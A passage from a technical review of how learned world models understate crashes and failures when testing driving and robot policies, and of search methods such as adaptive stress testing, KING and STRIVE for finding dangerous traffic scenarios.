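A separate experiment tested this objective on prescribed motion. The researchers took dangerous paths from STRIVE, a method that searches for traffic behaviour likely to cause a crash, and supplied them to the model as boxes. The model placed road users, especially pedestrians, more accurately with the weighting than without it. When the researchers shifted road users sideways, vehicles moved about 0.96 times the requested distance on screen and pedestrians about 0.84 times. The optimism bias should therefore matter less when a tester dictates the traffic, as in the layouts that control OmniDreams.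 It matters most when the world model has to predict whether a conflict will develop.

Showing more crashes is useful only if it helps distinguish dangerous plans from safe ones. To test this, the researchers selected 200 NAVSIM scenes in which one driving policy's path scored above 0.9 and another's scored below 0.2. The world model generated a video for each path, and a program scored the videos for close encounters, progress and comfort, then chose the path with the higher total. The chosen paths averaged 0.637 with Vista and 0.783 with the neutral model, while perfect choices would have averaged 0.959. Because the bad paths score between 0 and 0.2, these averages imply that the choice was right roughly 77 to 82 percent of the time with the neutral model and 58 to 66 percent with Vista, compared with 50 percent for random choices.

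In the last experiment, someone pulled a pedestrian dummy on a wheeled cart across the path of a real van in six trials. The researchers took 30 moments from before the dummy began to cross and 30 from when the human driver was braking for it. At each moment, they used the world model to compare driving on with braking, and counted the human's choice as correct.

Before the crossing, Vista was right every time and the neutral model 90 percent of the time. Once the dummy was crossing, Vista was right only 30 percent of the time and the neutral model every time. In all three of its mistakes, the neutral model braked slightly too early. In one of Vista's videos, the dummy stayed at about the same distance although the van was supposedly driving towards it, a fault also seen in the crash scenes. The result supports the main finding with footage from a different source, but the 60 moments come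 from six runs on one route, with the van approaching at only 7 to 14 km/h.

### What the bias does to a collision count

Suppose a tester runs a policy through many hazardous scenarios in a world model and counts the collisions. Let *p* be the share of runs that would really end in a collision, *r* the collision recall and *f* the false collision rate. The share of runs that show a collision is

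*q* = *r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)

Here *r* × *p* is the share of runs in which a real collision also appears in the model, and *f* × (1 − *p*) is the share in which a collision appears only in the model.

With Vista's *r* = 0.09 and *f* = 0.02, a policy that would crash in 5 percent of real runs gives a reading of 2.35 percent (0.09 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95). A policy that would crash twice as often gives 2.7 percent. With the neutral model's *r* = 0.86 and *f* = 0.08, the same two policies give 11.9 and 15.8 percent.

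The neutral model's rates are too high, but they are far more useful than Vista's for comparing policies. A tester would need about 1,200 runs of each policy to tell the two apart with the neutral model and about 31,000 with Vista, at the usual standard of 5 percent significance and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

A tester who knows both rates can also calculate *p* from *q*, using *p* = (*q* − *f*)/(*r* − *f*). With Vista's rates the divisor is only 0.07, so an error of half a percentage point in *q* becomes an error of about 7 points in *p*. With the neutral model's rates, the same error in *q* becomes an error of about 0.6 points.

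This example is only illustrative, because its recall comes from crashes half a second away and its false collision rate from ordinary driving. A hazard test contains many near misses, for which both rates could differ. The rates may also vary between policies. If a simulator slows the car mainly for policies that fail to brake, it would improve the worst policies' results most and could reverse a ranking.

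### How far the finding reaches

People judged by eye whether each generated video contained a collision. The researchers hid the model names and shuffled the order to guard against favouring their own model. Contact can still be hard to judge in a small, blurred image. Such mistakes could shift the figures by some percentage points, but could hardly account for the difference between 86 and 9 percent.

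A bigger concern is that the test gave the models only a single image, which shows where another car is but not how fast it is moving. A model might therefore reasonably predict that the car is keeping pace. In a closed-loop simulation, a world model usually has earlier frames as well, and Vista and GEM might do better with them.

The supplied path may also have revealed how the clip ended. The neutral model received the path as four positions spread over a clip of about four seconds. In clips that start half a second before impact, the frame timing puts all four positions after the crash. A path that stops abruptly could signal a crash to a model trained on thousands of them, but a policy's plan in a real test would contain no such cue. Some of the slowing in Vista's and GEM's videos might also reflect how the car moved after the impact. The neutral model's advantage is smaller in the NAVSIM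 scenes, which don't have this weakness.

The neutral model also had the advantage of training on clips from the same collection as the crash scenes, though from different videos. The researchers did not train a version without accident videos, so their comparison can't show how much of the improvement comes from the data.

Yang and colleagues come closer to isolating that effect. They trained their world model with and without clips from CARLA. One of the two simulated drivers in those clips chose its steering and speed at random, which produced the dangerous driving that real recordings lack. They then used each version to choose between two policies' paths in 300 NAVSIM scenes where exactly one policy succeeded. The chosen paths scored 74.1 with the CARLA clips and 69.7 without them, while Vista's choices scored 59.2 and the average of the two policies' paths scored 66.8. The clips account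 for only 4.4 of the 14.9 points between this model and Vista, so the rest must come from other differences between the models.

A generated crash can also be physically wrong. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight general video generators, including Google's Veo 3.1, on described crashes between two vehicles. It measured how much the vehicles' total momentum changed at impact, where 0 means no change. The generators scored between 0.68 and 0.96, compared with 0.31 for the reference crash videos. In one video, a van passed through another vehicle without pushing it aside. Any video without contact scored 1, so the results combine missing crashes with implausible ones and can't be used to calculate collision recall. Additional training on crash videos, with objectives that penalised physical errors, improved one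 generator's score from 0.89 to 0.65. Such videos aren't reliable evidence of how severe a crash would be.

A learned model doesn't have to be optimistic. *Jev with Foresight* (2026) describes a language model that predicts the positions of two self-driving cars in a simulator. On a roundabout, it missed 7.5 percent of dangerous actions and wrongly flagged 1.1 percent of safe ones. Its predictions cover every likely action of the other car, whereas the Wisconsin test took one video from each model per starting point. Predicting the positions of two simulated cars is also much simpler than generating camera images of a real street.

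The Wisconsin study is strong evidence that Vista and GEM miss imminent crashes under its test conditions. It did not test companies' private simulators, which may have much more data on collisions and near misses, but a developer could run the same kind of test on its own model. The 2026 survey *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* recommends reporting results on rare events separately because average urban driving is a weak test. The Wisconsin study illustrates this weakness, since all three of its models had nearly the same false collision rate on nuScenes.

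### Learned traffic models

Some simulators use a separate traffic model to decide where each road user goes. These models also learn from recordings, so they could have the same bias, but their best-documented fault is producing too many collisions. *AutoWorld* (Pourkeshavarz, Liu and Rhinehart, 2026) compared seven learned traffic models on nuPlan, a public set of recorded drives. The collision score, where lower is better, ranged from 8.14 for the paper's own model to 36.93 for the worst.

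Most of these collisions are probably spurious. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) evaluates simulated drivers on the assumption that human road users have almost no collisions, which is reasonable for ordinary recordings. Small errors in motion can prevent a collision that should happen, but in dense traffic they can also make neighbouring cars collide.

Developers therefore try to train their models to produce fewer collisions, and common scoring methods reward this. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes a realism score from a Waymo competition that compares simulated traffic with recordings and typically gives collisions double weight. Ordinary recordings contain very few crashes, so simulated traffic scores higher when it also has very few.

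In *Apollo World* (2026), Baidu, which runs a robotaxi service, describes training a traffic model to imitate recorded movements and then penalising it for collisions and close encounters. The collision rate fell from 1.51 to 0.60 percent, and the rate for collisions with the ego vehicle fell from 0.32 to 0.07 percent. The average distance from the recorded movements rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.78 metres. In normal use, a separate planner also takes over when a predicted movement would cause a collision, although testers can switch that planner off.

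Baidu then took safety-critical scenes that had ended in a collision when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements. When its traffic model controlled those vehicles instead, 93.68 percent of the collisions disappeared. Many of them should disappear, because a replayed car can't brake in response to another car. But nobody knows which of those drivers would have reacted in time on a real road, so the figure doesn't show how many of the collisions were artefacts of replay and how many were crashes that the traffic model hid. A policy that cuts in dangerously may look safe because every simulated driver makes room for it.

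Testers can also adjust how dangerous the traffic is. In a set of busy scenes, traffic in Baidu's model collided with the ego vehicle in 2.1 percent of cases on the most conservative setting, 3.8 percent by default and 15.6 percent on the most aggressive setting. *Scenario Dreamer* (2025) similarly reports that shifting another traffic model towards adversarial behaviour raised its rate of collisions with a rule-based planner by 7 percentage points.

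A collision rate from such a simulator therefore depends heavily on a setting that the tester chooses. None of these measurements came from starting a traffic model just before a real crash and checking whether the crash follows. They show that learned traffic can contain spurious collisions and that training can remove collisions, but not how many real collisions the models fail to reproduce.

### Language models that write scenarios

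There is little evidence on whether language models favour safe endings, because researchers usually ask them for dangerous scenarios. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, calls safety-critical scenarios a key application of language models that write driving scenarios. In *Seeking to Collide* (2025), a language model chose the most dangerous behaviour for another vehicle, and collisions occurred in 75 percent of 81 scenarios. *LLM-based Realistic Safety-Critical Driving Video Generation* (2025) reports consistently high success when a language model writes CARLA scripts for a requested type of crash, such as a rear-end collision. A script counted as a success only if it ran without errors and produced that crash.

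These results show that language models can produce crashes on request, but not which ending a model would produce if the prompt left the outcome open. The number of crashes in a generated set also depends partly on how the prompt is worded. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration* (2025) obtained more crash scenarios with prompts tailored to the task than with a simplified version.

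An optimism bias would also work differently when a language model writes a CARLA script, because the model sets the positions, speeds and timing, but the simulator computes whether there is a collision. The bias could make a hazard too mild, for example by having a pedestrian step out when the car is still 30 metres away, but it couldn't prevent a collision that the script had set up. Researchers could measure the bias by giving a language model the openings of real crash reports and counting how many of its continuations end in a crash.

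## Whether robot world models favour success

When a world model replaces a robot trial, it generates the camera images that follow each chunk of the policy's movements. A person or a vision-language model then labels the finished video as a success or a failure. Some world models also output a value, a number that estimates success directly.

Whether a robot succeeds at a task often depends on exactly how it touches an object. If a gripper closes two centimetres to the left of a cup and then rises, the cup should stay on the table. But developers train robot world models mainly on successful demonstrations, in which a person guides the robot through a task, and often leave out failed attempts. In almost all of these recordings, a cup rises with the gripper that closed near it. A model can learn to predict that result from how the scene looks and make little use of the robot's movements.

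Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models Dream of Success* that if the training data contain only one action sequence for each starting scene, a predictor that receives only the scene can fit the recorded outcomes exactly as well as one that also receives the actions. The proof doesn't show that a trained network will ignore the actions, because it could still learn their effects from similar scenes with different actions.

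At least one released model made almost no use of the actions. Cosmos Policy outputs robot actions, predicted images and a value, and one version controls a two-armed robot called ALOHA. When Xu and colleagues froze the recorded movements, reversed their order or opened both grippers, the predicted value changed by less than 0.01. They did not execute the altered movements, but it is hard to believe that none of the three changes would affect the chance of success.

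### MiraBench

*MiraBench* (2026) contains a clear example of the bias. Yang, Shen and colleagues gave the video generator Wan2.2 an image of a humanoid robot and a milk carton on a plate, with an instruction describing the robot trying and failing to lift the carton. In the generated video, the robot grasps and lifts the carton. An automatic check found the carton intact in all 16 frames it sampled, so a test of visual quality would have passed the video.

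MiraBench tests 12 model configurations. All receive a starting image, along with motor commands for six of them and a written description for the other six. The researchers took recorded tasks, such as moving an apple to a crate, and altered the movements in six ways: a weaker grip, a hand that opens while carrying, a hand that opens slightly too early, shaking arms, tilted wrists, and an arm that overshoots the object. For the models that take text, they described the same faults in words, such as a robot that grips an apple with 0.1 newton of force.

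Each model generated one video of the original task and one of the altered task. A vision-language model then compared seven pairs of frames from late in the two videos. If it judged most pairs the same, the run counted as biased, because the fault had made no visible difference to the outcome.

The models that receive motor commands avoided this bias in 13 to 49 percent of altered runs, averaging 22 percent. Those that receive text avoided it in 31 to 87 percent, averaging 52 percent. Nearly all the published scores are multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 altered runs per model, so small differences between models mean little.

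Larger models did no better. The robot world model DreamDojo scored 49 percent with 2 billion parameters and 13 percent with 14 billion. Further training on demonstrations by a humanoid robot raised the smaller version's completion of ordinary tasks from 14 to 92 percent, while its score on altered tasks fell from 49 to 23 percent. This would be expected if successful demonstrations cause the bias. But some of the fall may have a simpler cause, because a model that seldom showed a completed task before the further training would also seldom have shown one by mistake. The highest score, 87 percent for Wan2.1, may also partly reflect an inability to show completed tasks, since in one of its examples the robot failed the ordinary task as well.

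A bigger weakness is that the researchers assumed the altered movements would fail instead of executing them to check. Xu and colleagues executed the same six kinds of alteration on a simulated arm, and 1,196 of 1,680 altered runs still succeeded. Even at the greatest strength they tried, 53 percent succeeded. The two studies used different robots and alteration strengths, so this result can't be used to correct MiraBench's scores, but some of the videos that MiraBench counts as biased may have correctly shown success. The automatic judge also missed some biased videos. For one commercial generator, Happy Horse, it recognised only a third of those that human annotators had marked as biased. MiraBench therefore provides better evidence that models respond too little to altered actions than it does of how often they wrongly predict success.

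Yang and colleagues state that the Wan models had no training data on robot manipulation, so successful robot demonstrations can't explain the milk carton result. Wan2.2 learned from general video, in which people usually manage to lift what they reach for. It may also handle descriptions of failure poorly.

Content filtering is another possible cause, but this is only a hypothesis. If a developer removes violent or disturbing clips from general video, the model learns from fewer scenes in which a knife slips, hot liquid spills on someone or a car hits a pedestrian. It might be less likely to generate those outcomes in a test. Filtering would not explain a bias towards success in scenes with a dropped apple or an empty gripper, because a safety filter would not target such clips. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with the clips that filtering would remove and one without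 them, and give both the same dangerous actions.

### Optimism and failure to discriminate

A model that predicts the same outcome for every action, whether success or failure, is useless for testing. Xu and colleagues therefore measure optimism separately from discrimination, the ability to tell successful actions from failing ones.

Optimism here is the share of failing action sequences that the model gives a value above 0.5. It corresponds to the share of real crashes that a driving world model fails to show. The false alarm rate is the share of successful sequences that the model gives a value of 0.5 or less. Both rates depend on the threshold the tester sets.

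AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a model separates successful sequences from failing ones, without needing a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen successful sequence a higher value than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

The paper also describes a repair method called CureWM, which supplies the comparisons that ordinary demonstrations lack. It has four steps:

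1. Take a successful demonstration and choose a moment during the approach, grasp, carrying or placing.
2. Keep the movements before that moment and alter those after it, using MiraBench's six kinds of fault at several strengths.
3. Execute each altered sequence in a simulator or on the robot, and record whether it succeeds.
4. Train the released model further on its original data together with the altered runs, including the successful ones.

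The reason for including both outcomes follows from the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce. Suppose the same scene appears twice, once with an action that succeeds and once with an action that fails. A predictor that makes no use of the action must give both the same probability of success, *p*. With the usual logarithmic loss, the total penalty is

−log *p* − log(1 − *p*)

This is lowest at *p* = 0.5, where it equals 2 log 2, or about 1.39. A predictor that uses the action can bring the penalty close to zero by giving the first a probability near 1 and the second a probability near 0. Training on such pairs therefore rewards using the action. The released models have more complicated training objectives, so the calculation motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works.

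### Results on simulated tasks

The main test used LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks for a robot arm, and the matching version of Cosmos Policy. Both models trained for the same number of steps on the official data. The repaired model also trained on 242 failed and 580 successful altered runs, all from the LIBERO-Goal tasks. The table gives each result before and after the repair.

| Task set | Optimism | AUROC | False alarms |
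|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 79.6% → 30.2% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31.0% → 38.0% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64.0% → 47.7% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36.3% → 35.0% |
| LIBERO-Object | 53.9% → 37.4% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57.4% → 59.4% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the model went from chance to moderately good at telling successful actions from failing ones, but it also rejected more actions that really succeed. The 30.2 percent figure comes from the best of four training runs, which averaged 37.9 percent. Also, only 53 of the 484 failing sequences in the test came from demonstrations outside the official training data. On those 53, optimism fell from 28.3 to 11.3 percent, but those sequences came from just three demonstrations.

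The LIBERO-10 results show that low optimism alone does not mean a model can tell successes from failures. Both models gave almost every action a low value, so they rarely classified a failure as a success, but they also misclassified 99 percent of the successes. The training target for these values may be part of the cause. In a successful run, it shrinks by 1 percent for every step that remains, so a success 69 or more steps away has a target below 0.5, and LIBERO-10 contains long tasks. A lower threshold could reduce the false alarms but would not improve the AUROC, which stayed near chance.

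The formula for collision counts in driving also works here if failures replace collisions. For example, one policy might actually fail in 10 percent of runs and another in 30 percent. With the error rates for LIBERO-Goal, the unrepaired model would show failure rates of 30 and 28 percent, making the worse policy look slightly better. The repaired model would show 41 and 48 percent, which is the right order but far from the true rates. With the LIBERO-10 rates, both policies would appear to fail about 99 percent of the time. This is only an illustration, because the error rates come from altered demonstrations and a policy's own mistakes may look different.

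The repair worked for some faults but not others. AUROC rose from 0.45 to 0.86 for a weak grip and from 0.57 to 0.78 for an early release. It stayed at about 0.5 for shaking arms. For an arm that overshoots, it was already 0.88 and did not improve. For tilted wrists, AUROC rose from 0.41 to 0.72, but false alarms also rose from 35 to 68 percent, so the model seems to have partly learned that a tilted wrist means failure.

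Adding failures is not enough. The official training data already contained 300 failed runs, and showing those to the model more often left optimism at 78 percent. The researchers then ran the policy 8,000 times to collect 238 new failures and compared 140 of them with 140 failures from altered demonstrations. After training on the policy's own failures, the average value was 0.014 higher for successful actions than for failing ones, compared with 0.124 after training on the altered demonstrations. This comparison somewhat favours the altered demonstrations, because the test also consisted of altered demonstrations.

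Checking the outcomes also made a difference. In another experiment, the researchers labelled all the altered runs as failures, including the 580 that had succeeded. On the failures used in training, the resulting model's optimism was 10 percent, compared with 17 percent for the properly repaired model. But it gave successful actions an average value of only 0.147, and its optimism on new failures was 58 percent.

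In closed-loop tests, the policy acts on the generated images and never receives the value, but the repair improved the value more than the images. On one set of 231 failures, the share with a value above 0.5 fell from 73 to 28 percent after the repair, while the share with a predicted image closer to the successful ending fell only from 56 to 45 percent. A tester could therefore see a value that correctly predicts failure while the policy still receives images of success.

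### Results on a physical arm

Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a real Franka arm that picks up a cup and places it elsewhere. They used Ctrl-World, a world model that generates video but no value, and first adapted it to their laboratory with successful demonstrations. They then executed altered movements on the arm. Using the model's compressed representation of images, they compared each generated image with the recorded endings of the failed run and the matching successful run. For 65 of 71 failed runs, the generated image was closer to the successful ending.

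They then trained one copy of the model on 31 ordinary successes, and another on the same successes plus 90 failed and 24 successful altered runs. In two evaluations with 30 new failing sequences in total, the copy trained only on successes predicted a success-like ending 27 times, and the copy also trained on failures did so 10 times. AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.90.

Three people also judged videos of 15 of the failing sequences, without knowing which model had made each video. By majority vote, they saw a success in 8 of the videos made before the repair training and in none of those made after it, while the image comparison had counted 13 and 6. The image comparison therefore overstates how often a viewer would see a success, and the figure of 65 in 71 may be too high for the same reason. For successful actions, the viewers recognised success in three of five videos before the repair training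 and in all five after it, so the training had not simply made the model show failure regardless of the actions.

The evidence covers one arm and two objects, and the repaired copy trained on 145 different runs while the other copy trained on 31. A repair made with the cup did not improve predictions for picking up a cube. A laboratory using the method would probably have to produce real failures for each task, which removes part of the reason for using a world model. Producing those failures would also be unsafe for some of the hazards testers care about most.

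### How, where and when policies fail

These experiments gave each world model a fixed sequence of movements. In a closed-loop test, the policy chooses its movements from the images the world model generates, so one wrong image can change everything that follows. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran closed-loop tests in seven world models. Its main results use RoboTwin, a conventional physics simulator for two-armed robots, as the reference. Five policies attempted 20 tasks, with 50 runs per task in RoboTwin and matching runs in each world model.

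Developers often check a world model by asking whether policies that succeed more in reality also succeed more in the model. DW05 did best of the seven world models on this measure, with an average correlation of 0.60 with the reference. The others ranged from −0.31 to 0.26. Results from repeated RoboTwin runs had a correlation of 0.94 with the original results, so chance explains little of the disagreement between the world models and the reference.

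The researchers also compared three features of the failures:

- **Type:** People labelled each failure as a planning error, such as reaching for the wrong object, or an execution error, such as dropping the right one. The world models misstated how often each type occurred by 16 to 34 percentage points on average. Repeated reference runs differed by 6 points.
- **Stage:** In a task that involves arranging blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66 percent of reference runs and while placing it in 16 percent. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6 and 46 percent. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would work on the wrong skill.
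- **Boundary:** The researchers chose 60 pairs of similar scenes between which the policy's success rate changed sharply in RoboTwin. In 95 percent of comparisons, the world model showed a smaller change than the reference.

The weakness at boundaries matters most for a tester looking for hazards. In one pair, a policy picked up a bottle in every reference run when it stood at −60 degrees, and in none when it stood at −80 degrees. Of the seven world models, four showed more success at the second angle, one showed no change, and two showed a fall of 20 percentage points where the true fall was 100. A tester using these models who turned the bottle a little at a time would probably not discover that the policy stops working.

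A change that is too small is evidence that the models respond too weakly to the scene. It does not by itself prove optimism, since a model that predicted failure at both angles would produce the same result. DW05 also shows that agreement on success rates is weak evidence of agreement on the details. Its correlation for the stages at which policies failed was only 0.05, compared with 0.90 for repeated reference runs.

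### Learning from implausible videos

CureWM needs the real outcome of every altered action. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using errors visible in the generated video. If a gripper misses an object and the object rises anyway, the video is wrong, whatever would have happened on a real robot.

The researchers changed the end point of recorded arm movements and used their world model to generate videos of the result. They trained a vision-language model to detect faults in the robot, the objects and their interaction, using about 45,000 videos from several models in which human annotators had marked faults. They then used reinforcement learning to train the world model to generate videos with fewer detected faults. In a test with 160 altered movements, judged by three people, the share of videos with an interaction fault fell from 48.1 to 6.3 percent.

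To test whether this improved estimates of success, the researchers gave the world model 240 action sequences from four VLAs on three RoboTwin tasks, each in an easy and a hard setting. People judged the generated videos, and the simulator supplied the true outcomes. The average error in the estimated success rate was 7.08 percentage points, compared with 12.92 for the baseline. Each of the 24 combinations of task, policy and setting had only 10 runs on average, so these errors equal about 17 successes in the 240 runs, down from 31. The estimated overall success rate was only 0.42 points too high. The baseline tended to show completed tasks after failed grasps, especially for policies that seldom succeeded.

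The method removes impossible successes more reliably than plausible but false ones. If a video shows the gripper landing exactly on the object and lifting it, the fault detector has no reason to reject it, even if the real gripper would have missed. Results for another model, GE-Sim 2.0, suggest that this limitation matters. Only 7.5 percent of its videos had interaction faults in DreamTrue's test. Yet in WorldFailBench, its correlation for the stages of failure was about zero, and it was one of the two models that reduced the bottle's fall in success to 20 points. The tests used different robots and scenes, but plausible contact does not guarantee the right outcome in a closed loop.

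### Errors in the opposite direction

Robot simulators can understate success as well as overstate it. Google DeepMind's simulator, based on its video model Veo, predicted lower success rates than real robots achieved. Faulty images are one possible explanation for such results. If a generated cup deforms or sinks into the gripper, a policy may fail a task that it would complete in reality. In MiraBench, annotators found solid objects clearly passing through each other in 55 to 70 percent of videos from three of four models, and in 7 percent from the fourth.

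A single model can also make both kinds of error. The unrepaired model on LIBERO-Goal accepted 80 percent of failing actions and rejected 31 percent of successful ones. If those rates applied to whole policies, the model would correctly estimate the success rate of a policy that succeeds 72 percent of the time, because the two errors would cancel, but it would estimate an 80 percent success rate for a policy that never succeeds.

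## Searching for dangerous traffic behaviour

In the van example, a person decided that the pedestrian would step out when the car was 8 metres away. A search program can set this distance instead. It varies how the pedestrian or nearby drivers behave until it finds behaviour that leads the policy into a collision or a near miss. Researchers use the term "adversary" for the road user that the program controls, although a real person who behaved the same way might just be careless.

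Danger alone is easy to produce. A program with full control of another car could drive it head-on into the ego vehicle at top speed, and the crash would reveal nothing about the policy. Search methods therefore weigh danger against plausibility. In general form, they look for the behaviour *b* that maximises

*D*(*b*, *π*) + *λ* × *P*(*b*)

where *π* is the policy under test. The danger term *D* is large when the rollout ends in a collision or comes close to one. The plausibility term *P* is large when real road users often behave this way, and *λ* sets how much plausibility counts. With *λ* at zero, the program returns the head-on attack. With a very large *λ*, it returns ordinary traffic in which nothing happens.

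Plausibility is the harder term to define, because recordings of ordinary traffic contain so few crashes that a model of such traffic assigns a low probability to almost any path to a crash. The objective also doesn't rule out unavoidable crashes. If a pedestrian steps out 2 metres ahead of a car doing 30 km/h, the behaviour is dangerous and fairly plausible, but no driver could stop in time.

### Adaptive stress testing

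Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in a failure. Engineers first used it on an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) adapted it to cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*. In their example, a car drives towards a pedestrian crossing at 25 mph, controlled by a simple rule that makes it brake for the nearest pedestrian in the road.

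The search program controls everything uncertain in the simulator. At each time step it chooses how each pedestrian accelerates and how large an error the car's sensors make in measuring the pedestrian's position and speed. The simulator moves everyone forward, and the program receives a reward:

- **No collision yet:** −log(1 + *M*), where *M* measures how unusual the chosen step is. For a single quantity, *M* is the number of standard deviations from the average, which here means steady walking and perfect sensors.
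- **Collision:** 0, and the run ends.
- **Time runs out:** −10,000, and a further −1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian.

With these numbers, the search prioritises finding any collision over finding a likely one. A run that ends 3 metres short of a collision receives a penalty of 13,000, while the total penalty for unusual behaviour in the collisions that the program found was between 1.7 and 161.

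The program learns by trial and error, which can take many simulator steps. Koren and colleagues compared Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a branching tree of choices, with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to make the choices. Reinforcement learning needed 800,000 to a million steps in each of three scenarios. Tree search needed about 490 million in one, 1.6 billion in another and 1.85 million in the third. The paper reports that reinforcement learning cut the number of steps by more than 99 percent across all scenarios, but the reduction in the third was 57 percent.

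In two of the three scenarios, the pedestrian was to blame for the collision. In the other, the pedestrian walked almost steadily from the pavement into the road, and the car hit them because its driving rule ignored anyone who had not yet reached the road. That collision exposed a flaw in the car and required almost no strange behaviour from the pedestrian. Its best path scored 1.7, compared with 62 and 52 for the other two, where a lower score means less strange behaviour.

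Adaptive stress testing is known to find collisions that the car can't avoid. If the car brakes well, the most likely remaining collision is one where the pedestrian walks into it. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, changed the reward to discourage this. They used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules that define safe distances and the proper response when a distance becomes unsafe. A collision counted only if the car had broken those rules for more than a chosen share of the time steps.

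With the original reward, the car was not at fault in the most common type of collision. In one collision under this reward, a pedestrian walked into the side of a passing car. With the new reward, the car broke the rules before every collision, and in most cases did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one of these collisions, sensor errors led the car to drive on when a pedestrian walked out in front of it.

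The new reward would still miss the flaw in the van example. Under the rules Corso and colleagues used, an action can be improper only once a collision is imminent, so a car that approaches a blocked view too fast and then brakes as hard as the rules require has not acted improperly.

Corso and colleagues also tried to reduce repetition among the failures found. In a scene with two cars and two pedestrians, the original method returned 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian came too close to a car that had already stopped. They then rewarded paths that differed from those already found. Of the 25 new failures, a car braked too little for a pedestrian in 4, a car followed another too closely in 6, and the pedestrian was still at fault in 15. The researchers tested this reward and the rule-based one separately, so the effect of combining them is unknown.

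A camera-based end-to-end policy receives no separate measurement of a pedestrian's speed, so the program can't add errors to that measurement and has to rely on changes in physical behaviour. Finding the most likely path to a failure also doesn't measure the failure rate, which testers estimate with other methods such as dense reinforcement learning.

### KING

Adaptive stress testing shows how well a run went, but not which change would have improved it. A gradient provides that information by showing how a small change in each input would alter the result.

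Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues (2022), in *KING*, used gradients to adjust the steering and acceleration of the vehicles around the ego vehicle. A 20-second run has 80 time steps, so with four adversaries the program adjusts 640 numbers. It minimises the cost

*C* = *d* + *λ* × *c*<sub>others</sub> + *γ* × *c*<sub>road</sub>

Here *d* is the average distance between the ego vehicle and the closest adversary. The other terms, weighted by *λ* and *γ*, penalise adversaries that come too close to one another or leave the road.

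The program simulates the whole run, with the policy reacting as it normally would. It then uses the equations of vehicle motion to calculate how changing each steering or acceleration value would affect the objective function, shifts all the values slightly and runs the simulation again.

KING's gradient calculation ignores how a change in an adversary's path affects what the policy sees and does, though the policy still reacts to the change in the next run. Including this effect would require gradients through the image renderer and the policy itself. Because KING doesn't need these gradients, it can be used in CARLA, whose graphics engine doesn't provide them, and with policies whose parameters the tester can't see.

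Hanselmann and colleagues tried KING on 80 routes with one, two or four adversaries. The policy under test, AIM-BEV, received an overhead map of the true positions of other vehicles. With three minutes of computing per route, KING found a collision in 82.5 percent of cases. The version with complete gradients found one in 75.8 percent, because each attempt took longer. The best of five methods without gradients reached 68.3 percent. The paper describes KING's success rate as 20 percent higher, which is the relative difference and equals a gap of 14 percentage points.

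Even random search, with time for roughly 130 attempts per route, found collisions in 66.7 percent of cases. A single random attempt would cause a collision less often, but the result still shows how fragile the policy was. The same policy had collided on only 17.5 percent of routes in hand-written scenarios at busy junctions.

KING was also effective against TransFuser, an end-to-end policy that uses a camera and lidar. With four adversaries, KING found collisions in at least 80 percent of scenarios. In about a fifth of all scenarios, a rule-based expert with access to the true state of the traffic could not avoid the crash either. Hanselmann and colleagues later used the avoidable collisions as training data.

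KING sets only weak requirements for plausible behaviour. An adversary must stay on the road, avoid other adversaries and move in ways a car physically can, but nothing in the optimisation objective favours human behaviour. In one example, the adversary stops in the middle of a junction and TransFuser fails to slow down. Real drivers sometimes stop there, but KING cannot estimate how often.

### STRIVE

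STRIVE, introduced in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021), replaces those simple penalties with a model of traffic trained on nuScenes. The model represents each vehicle's future motion as a short list of numbers, called a latent vector. A decoder turns the vectors of all vehicles into paths that fit together, so a small change to a vector usually gives a different but still ordinary-looking path.

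The method was built for planners, which receive the positions of other vehicles instead of camera images. The search has five steps:

1. Take an eight-second recorded scene, keep the first two seconds fixed and find latent vectors that reproduce the other six.
2. Decode the vectors into paths, run the planner among those vehicles and record where it drives.
3. Adjust a stand-in for the planner inside the traffic model until its path matches the recorded one. The real planner provides no gradients, but the stand-in does.
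4. Use those gradients to change the other vehicles' vectors so that one vehicle comes closer to the stand-in, and return to step 2.
5. After a collision, search for a path that would have avoided it, and discard the scenario if there is none.

Step 4 also penalises vectors that the traffic model considers unlikely. Rempe and colleagues found that a strong penalty made it hard for any vehicle to hit the planner, because the model had learned from recordings without collisions. The same gap in the data makes crashes disappear from driving world models. The researchers therefore multiplied each vehicle's penalty by 1 − *δ*, where *δ* is close to 1 for the vehicle nearest to a collision. This means the penalty, which is the main measure of plausibility, almost vanishes for the vehicle whose behaviour decides the test, although the decoder and the equations of vehicle motion still constrain it.

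The learned model nevertheless helped. Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a method that adjusts one vehicle's acceleration directly, much as KING does. Where both methods caused a collision, STRIVE's adversary accelerated about half as hard on average (0.98 against 2.00 metres per second squared) and left the drivable area less often. A safe path existed in 83.5 percent of STRIVE's cases and 73.4 percent of the other method's. The comparison used a recorded human path in place of a planner, so the ego vehicle could not react.

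STRIVE caused collisions in 27.4 percent of scenes with a rule-based planner that did react, compared with 1.2 percent when the same scenes ran unchanged. That planner could not change lanes, and head-on collisions were the most common result. The search found a design flaw that the planner's developers already knew about.

### SAFE-SIM

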